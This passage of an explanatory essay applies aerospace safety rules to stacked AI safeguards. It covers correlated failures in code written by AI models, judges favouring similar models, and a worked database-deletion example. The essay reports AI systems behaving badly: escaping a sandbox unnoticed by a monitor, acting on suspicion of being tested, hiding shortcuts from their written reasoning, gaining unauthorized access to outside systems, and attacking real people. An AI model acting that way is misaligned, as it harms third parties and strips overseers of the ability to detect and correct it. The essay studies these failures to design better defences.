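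The value of the independent backup depended on how long the crew would be exposed and whether anyone could repair the main system in time. An AI that drafts documents isn't much like either vehicle, since someone can usually stop it, but an AI that controls equipment in real time has the same problem as Orion.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Backup software helps only if its programmers don't repeat the mistakes in the original. The most direct evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system chooses each output by a vote among the versions.

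In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and much of the difficulty lay in the geometry. After passing 200 trial cases, each version ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a small number of faults, especially in the geometric calculations.

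*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Twenty-three models in five coding tools each attempted the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the 200 trial cases and were then tested on the million inputs, where 27 never failed.

The rest often failed together. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That comparison understates the problem, because most of the expected joint failures involve one very poor version that failed 10,469 times. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

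Changing the language or the coding tool didn't remove the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many versions made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. But when the points form a long, flat triangle, they also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side.

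Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI is useful.

The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one poor version caused over half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, much closer to 131. Voting is very good at suppressing the failures of a program like that, but anyone could also find it by testing and discard it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, presumably because two versions with the same mistake outvoted the third. The experiment also covers only one specification, and each combination of tool, model and language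 produced only one program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much broader study, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Reliability, which they defined as the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The gain with five programs was only 44% of what independent failures would have given, which implies that independence would have raised reliability to roughly 0.95.

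The choice of model mattered most. Prompts made little difference, even when they asked for unconventional solutions. Three programs from the same model captured 27% of the possible gain, and five captured 24%. Groups that included different models captured 44%. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 69% with five programs. But no combination beat GPT-OSS, the strongest model, used alone. Its reliability was 0.98, and groups that mixed it with the next best partner, GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

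The overlap was stronger on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Nogueira and colleagues measured it with a score that is zero when two programs fail independently. The average rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that increase occurred because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. Converted to an ordinary correlation coefficient, the two averages are very roughly 0.7 and 0.8. This increase is smaller but still unwelcome, because people usually add a backup for the unusual cases.

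Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and didn't account for how the grid's values were arranged. A developer who saw only the test results might have thought those programs were diverse.

### AI judges and similar models

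A monitor has a different job from the system it watches, so it might avoid that system's mistakes even if both run on similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Without an answer key, nine models judged the free-text answers of other models, 39 in all, to 8,707 difficult questions. The researchers separately used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each answering model.

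Two accurate models will agree often by chance, simply because both are usually right. The basic measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, we would expect both to be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to each option.

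Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. Keeping a model from marking its own work is therefore not enough to prevent this bias. The result suggests that Bar, the monitor in the comments on Wentworth's essay, will miss more of the bad plans made by Foo, the planner, if the two are built on similar models.

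Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models became more alike as the models became more capable. But in code, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Goel and colleagues looked at which wrong answer a model chooses in a multiple-choice test, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a program fails, after removing the worst programs. Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so it would be rash to assume that better models will make monitoring either more or less independent.

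### From programs and quizzes to safeguards

Nogueira's programs captured some of the gain even though they were far from independent, as people who favor stacking would expect. Safeguards also have an advantage over programs that vote. Two programs with the same mistake can outvote a correct one, but if each of three safeguards can block an action, the third can still block it when the other two share a blind spot. The same overlap should therefore do less damage to a stack of safeguards than it did in these experiments, though letting any one safeguard block an action also causes more false alarms.

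The programs in the experiments also all did the same job from the same description. Safety training, an output filter and a switch that cuts the power do different jobs, so their failures may well have less in common, though that may not hold if the filter is a copy of the model it filters. The coding results aren't enough to settle this, and the results on AI judges concern honest factual errors, which are only one kind of failure a monitor has to catch.

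Ghanem mainly advises looking at what the safeguards have in common rather than at who supplies them. Standards for independent verification require the checker to have separate staff, management and funding. Two companies can meet those requirements and still license the same model. Even models from different vendors are often trained on much the same public data. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 C programs from nine models, in which at least 62% had security vulnerabilities and the models made broadly the same errors.

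A different kind of check can restore independence for the faults it covers. A mathematical proof that a program never writes outside its allotted memory doesn't depend on another model's judgment, though the program could still do the wrong thing. A human reviewer can also be independent, but Ghanem points out that a person who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent.

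Ghanem proposes that developers measure this directly by planting known flaws that the AI did not write, then comparing how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the AI's own flaws. If the checker misses 5% of the planted flaws and 20% of the AI's, the ratio is 4, so four times as many flaws escape as multiplying the separate failure rates would predict. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The ratio can fall below 1 if the checker is strongest where the AI is weakest, which is what Dung and Mai hoped to find by pairing techniques with different weaknesses. Nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that write, defend and test the same software fail together across all three jobs.

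## Whether the rules fit an AI system that can act against its safeguards

A shared cause defeats several safeguards by accident. An AI system that chooses its own actions could also defeat them by steering towards situations in which they fail. Neither the beta-factor model nor the aerospace rules account for this. The model has no term for it, and the rules count only failures and mistakes, not the actions of an opponent.

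Two aerospace safety documents explicitly exclude deliberate harm. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal behind the amended airliner rule, defines an "event" as something that originates outside the airplane, such as a gust, icing or a bird strike, and says the term "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The rule does cover human mistakes, as "errors", so a manufacturer has to consider a mechanic who fits a part backwards but not one who sabotages the airplane. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Failure Tolerance for Occupant Safety of Suborbital Vehicles* (2020), which applies to craft that carry people into space without reaching orbit, similarly "does not address malfunctions caused by malicious attacks on software systems".

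Aviation also defends against attackers, for example with passenger screening and locked cockpit doors, but under separate rules from those for equipment failures. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from how often similar valves have stuck, but past frequencies are a poor guide to sabotage because a saboteur looks for the valve that nobody is guarding.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, use the traditional distinction between safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security, which concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. An AI that works against its safeguards has features of both problems, since it harms its surroundings and can adapt to the defenses. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, calls AI that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals a new kind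 of insider threat.

### Why selection changes the arithmetic

An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks in many steps, doesn't need to be hostile to have this effect. If it compares many ways of finishing a task and keeps the one most likely to work, it will discard actions that a safeguard would block. Any harmful actions that remain are ones that every safeguard misses. Training can have the same effect without any planning by the agent, because rewarding finished tasks strengthens whatever behavior got past the safeguards.

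Suppose each of *n* independent safeguards misses a fraction *p* of harmful actions. A harmful action that arises by chance gets past all of them with probability *pⁿ*. If the agent can choose among *N* harmful actions, the chance that at least one would get past them all is

P(a gap exists) = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ.

The table shows the results when each safeguard misses one harmful action in a hundred.

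| Harmful actions to choose from | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

If three safeguards together would let through one accident in a million, there is therefore a 63% chance that at least one of a million options gets past all three. This calculation assumes the safeguards are independent, so the problem is separate from shared causes of failure. A fourth independent safeguard cuts the chance to 1%. Independent layers are therefore still worth adding, even though the multiplied failure rates should be distrusted when the agent can choose among options.

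The formula describes a worst case because it assumes that the agent can tell in advance which actions the safeguards won't block. If the agent has to find out by trying, each blocked attempt gives people a chance to notice and shut it down.

Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at avoiding detection. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In one experiment, AISI researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning.

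A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of its runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected exit. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off and asked for the behavior, so the result measures ability rather than inclination. The monitor caught nearly every case in which getting out required the most complex actions.

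### Many failures are ordinary errors

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists three things that monitoring should detect: mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies. The aerospace rules fit mistakes well. An agent that confuses two customers' files isn't looking for a gap in its monitor, so the monitor's average failure rate is a reasonable guide to the risk.

Even some serious incidents began with errors of a kind that NASA's rules cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.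 The tests therefore depended heavily on isolation from the internet, which a single mistake removed. NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to survive one operator mistake even after something else has failed, and a test environment built to that standard would have had at least one more barrier.

One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude could have missed some cases if it shares a blind spot with the models under review.

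Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. So for now, monitors often deal with misbehavior that the model hasn't hidden well.

But an ordinary error can also lead a model to look for other ways to complete its task. AISI once misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve, and the model kept trying other means until it triggered a security alert, though no damage followed. A rule about failures covers the misconfiguration but not how persistently the model will look for another route.

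### Tests that a model can recognize

NASA wants projects to test their inhibits, and to verify that the inhibits are independent, under operational conditions. If engineers reproduce the pressure, temperature and vibration of flight, a valve on a test stand should behave as it would in space. A model, however, might behave differently just because it detects that it is being tested. Byrnes's worry about distribution shift then applies even if the test matches real use in every other respect.

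凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more direct evidence from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the model's behavior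 changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

A bad result remains informative even if the model suspected a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had no part in its test. In simulated replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model's reasoning about simulation. A good result is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

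Developers also have to verify the monitor, and training can weaken it without anyone noticing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of actual shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the decline.

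Anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. This resembles the latent failures that the FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate or find sooner. The agency cites the 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as an example. Nobody had detected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, and when a short circuit also occurred, the reverser deployed in flight and 223 people died.

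Safeguards are easier to verify when they work regardless of what the model decides. For example, engineers can check that a database rejects an unauthorized command without involving the model. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI (2026) wrote that its own test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### When stopping is safe

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs the tests. Stopping the tests was safe because nobody needed them to run continuously. Much of the drafting, summarizing and analysis that AI systems do can also stop safely, so a fail-safe design is enough for it.

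Stopping is dangerous if people depend on the service. If an AI that dispatches ambulances is switched off mid-shift, people could die, so the service needs to be fail-operational, with staff or simpler software ready to take over. Even when nobody depends on the service, an agent that stops halfway through a task can leave it in a dangerous state. If it has moved half of a hospital's appointments to a new system, the safe course may be to finish the current batch and give the staff a list of what remains before stopping.

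Someone must also stop the system in time. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. That response would be far too slow for a system like the Shuttle's flight controls.

### Pairing an unproven controller with a trusted backup

Runtime assurance lets avionics engineers use a controller that they can't fully verify. The unproven controller flies the aircraft while a simple, thoroughly checked program compares the aircraft's state with a safe boundary. If the aircraft gets too close to the boundary, the program switches control to an equally simple backup. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general principle that when engineers have only weak assurance that a component is safe, another component has to compensate, such as a "guard"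 that performs strongly assured checks while the system runs.

The guard has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to recover. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 meters and is descending at 40 meters per second. The backup takes one second to gain control and then slows the descent by 10 meters per second every second. The aircraft loses 40 meters during the first second and another 40² / (2 × 10) = 80 meters while it levels out. The guard therefore has to switch at 420 meters or higher.

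The guard limits the aircraft's descent in the same way whether the controller has a bug or bad intentions, as long as the controller can't alter the guard or its altitude readings. This makes runtime assurance the part of avionics practice that best suits an AI that might act against its safeguards.

A guard works only if engineers can define its boundary in measurable terms. Nuclear plants use limits on pressure, temperature and flow, but nobody has an equivalent for good legal advice. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to faulty safety requirements or the work behind them, rather than to a failure to check that the design met its requirements. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, whose requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor. A guard would likewise enforce a wrong boundary as reliably as a right one.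 The backup must also be able to do the job. Simple software can level an aircraft's wings, but it can't take over every task that people might give an AI.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or defense in depth in the company and government AI safety frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on weak forms of testing and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. The leading developers have since added monitors, but a monitor that is itself a large AI model is not a simple, strongly assured guard.

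### A constructed example: an agent that can delete records

A company might use an AI agent that tidies its customer database and can permanently delete records. The company relies on three safeguards. Safety training should make the agent refuse harmful deletions, a monitor built on the same model can block them, and a manager approves each batch after reading a summary written by that model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another.

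NASA's old directive required three inhibits where an operation could kill someone and two where it could end the mission. Losing the records is closer to losing a mission, so the company seems to need two inhibits. It has three if the training counts, but that is doubtful because training affects which commands the agent issues and doesn't stop an issued command from reaching the database.

The safeguards are also not independent. Suppose the company must keep closed accounts by law, but the agent mistakes them for duplicates. Its training doesn't stop it from deleting them, because removing duplicates is routine. The monitor makes the same mistake, and the manager approves the deletion after reading that 40,000 duplicates are ready to be deleted. If the three safeguards were independent and each missed one harmful deletion in ten, one in a thousand would get through. But if the training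 misses one in ten, the monitor misses six in ten of those, and the manager misses nine in ten of the rest, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054, or about one in nineteen.

The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of occurrences that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". Until the company can show that its safeguards fail independently, it should treat their joint failure as a single failure and count the three safeguards as one inhibit.

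Testing the safeguards doesn't make the count of them reliable. The agent may recognize a staged test of its training. The company can plant harmful deletions to test the monitor, but those may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes. Testing the manager is simpler, since the company can put errors in some summaries and see how many the manager catches. But even a careful manager will approve a summary that contains no clue that the accounts are closed.

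The company might point to its nightly backups. NASA wouldn't count them if it treated them like a fire extinguisher, because they repair the damage after the deletion. A 30-day delay before permanent erasure has a better claim, since staff can cancel the deletion before any data is lost, much as NASA accepts software that recovers before a hazard becomes a catastrophe. The delay counts only if someone checks the pending deletions and the agent can't shorten it. (This example combines the cancelled directive's rule on inhibits with the crewed standard's rule on emergency equipment. NASA applied them to different kinds of systems.)

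The company could get two real inhibits by moving them outside the model. First, an ordinary program could reject any deletion that includes a closed account or more than 100 records. Second, the database could require a key that only the manager holds, and the manager could check the list of records instead of a summary. Engineers can test the program and the key requirement by submitting forbidden deletions, so it doesn't matter whether the agent can recognize a test. They should also check that no single administrator account can switch off both. Stopping is a safe state here because if either inhibit blocks a legitimate deletion, the records stay in the database for another day.
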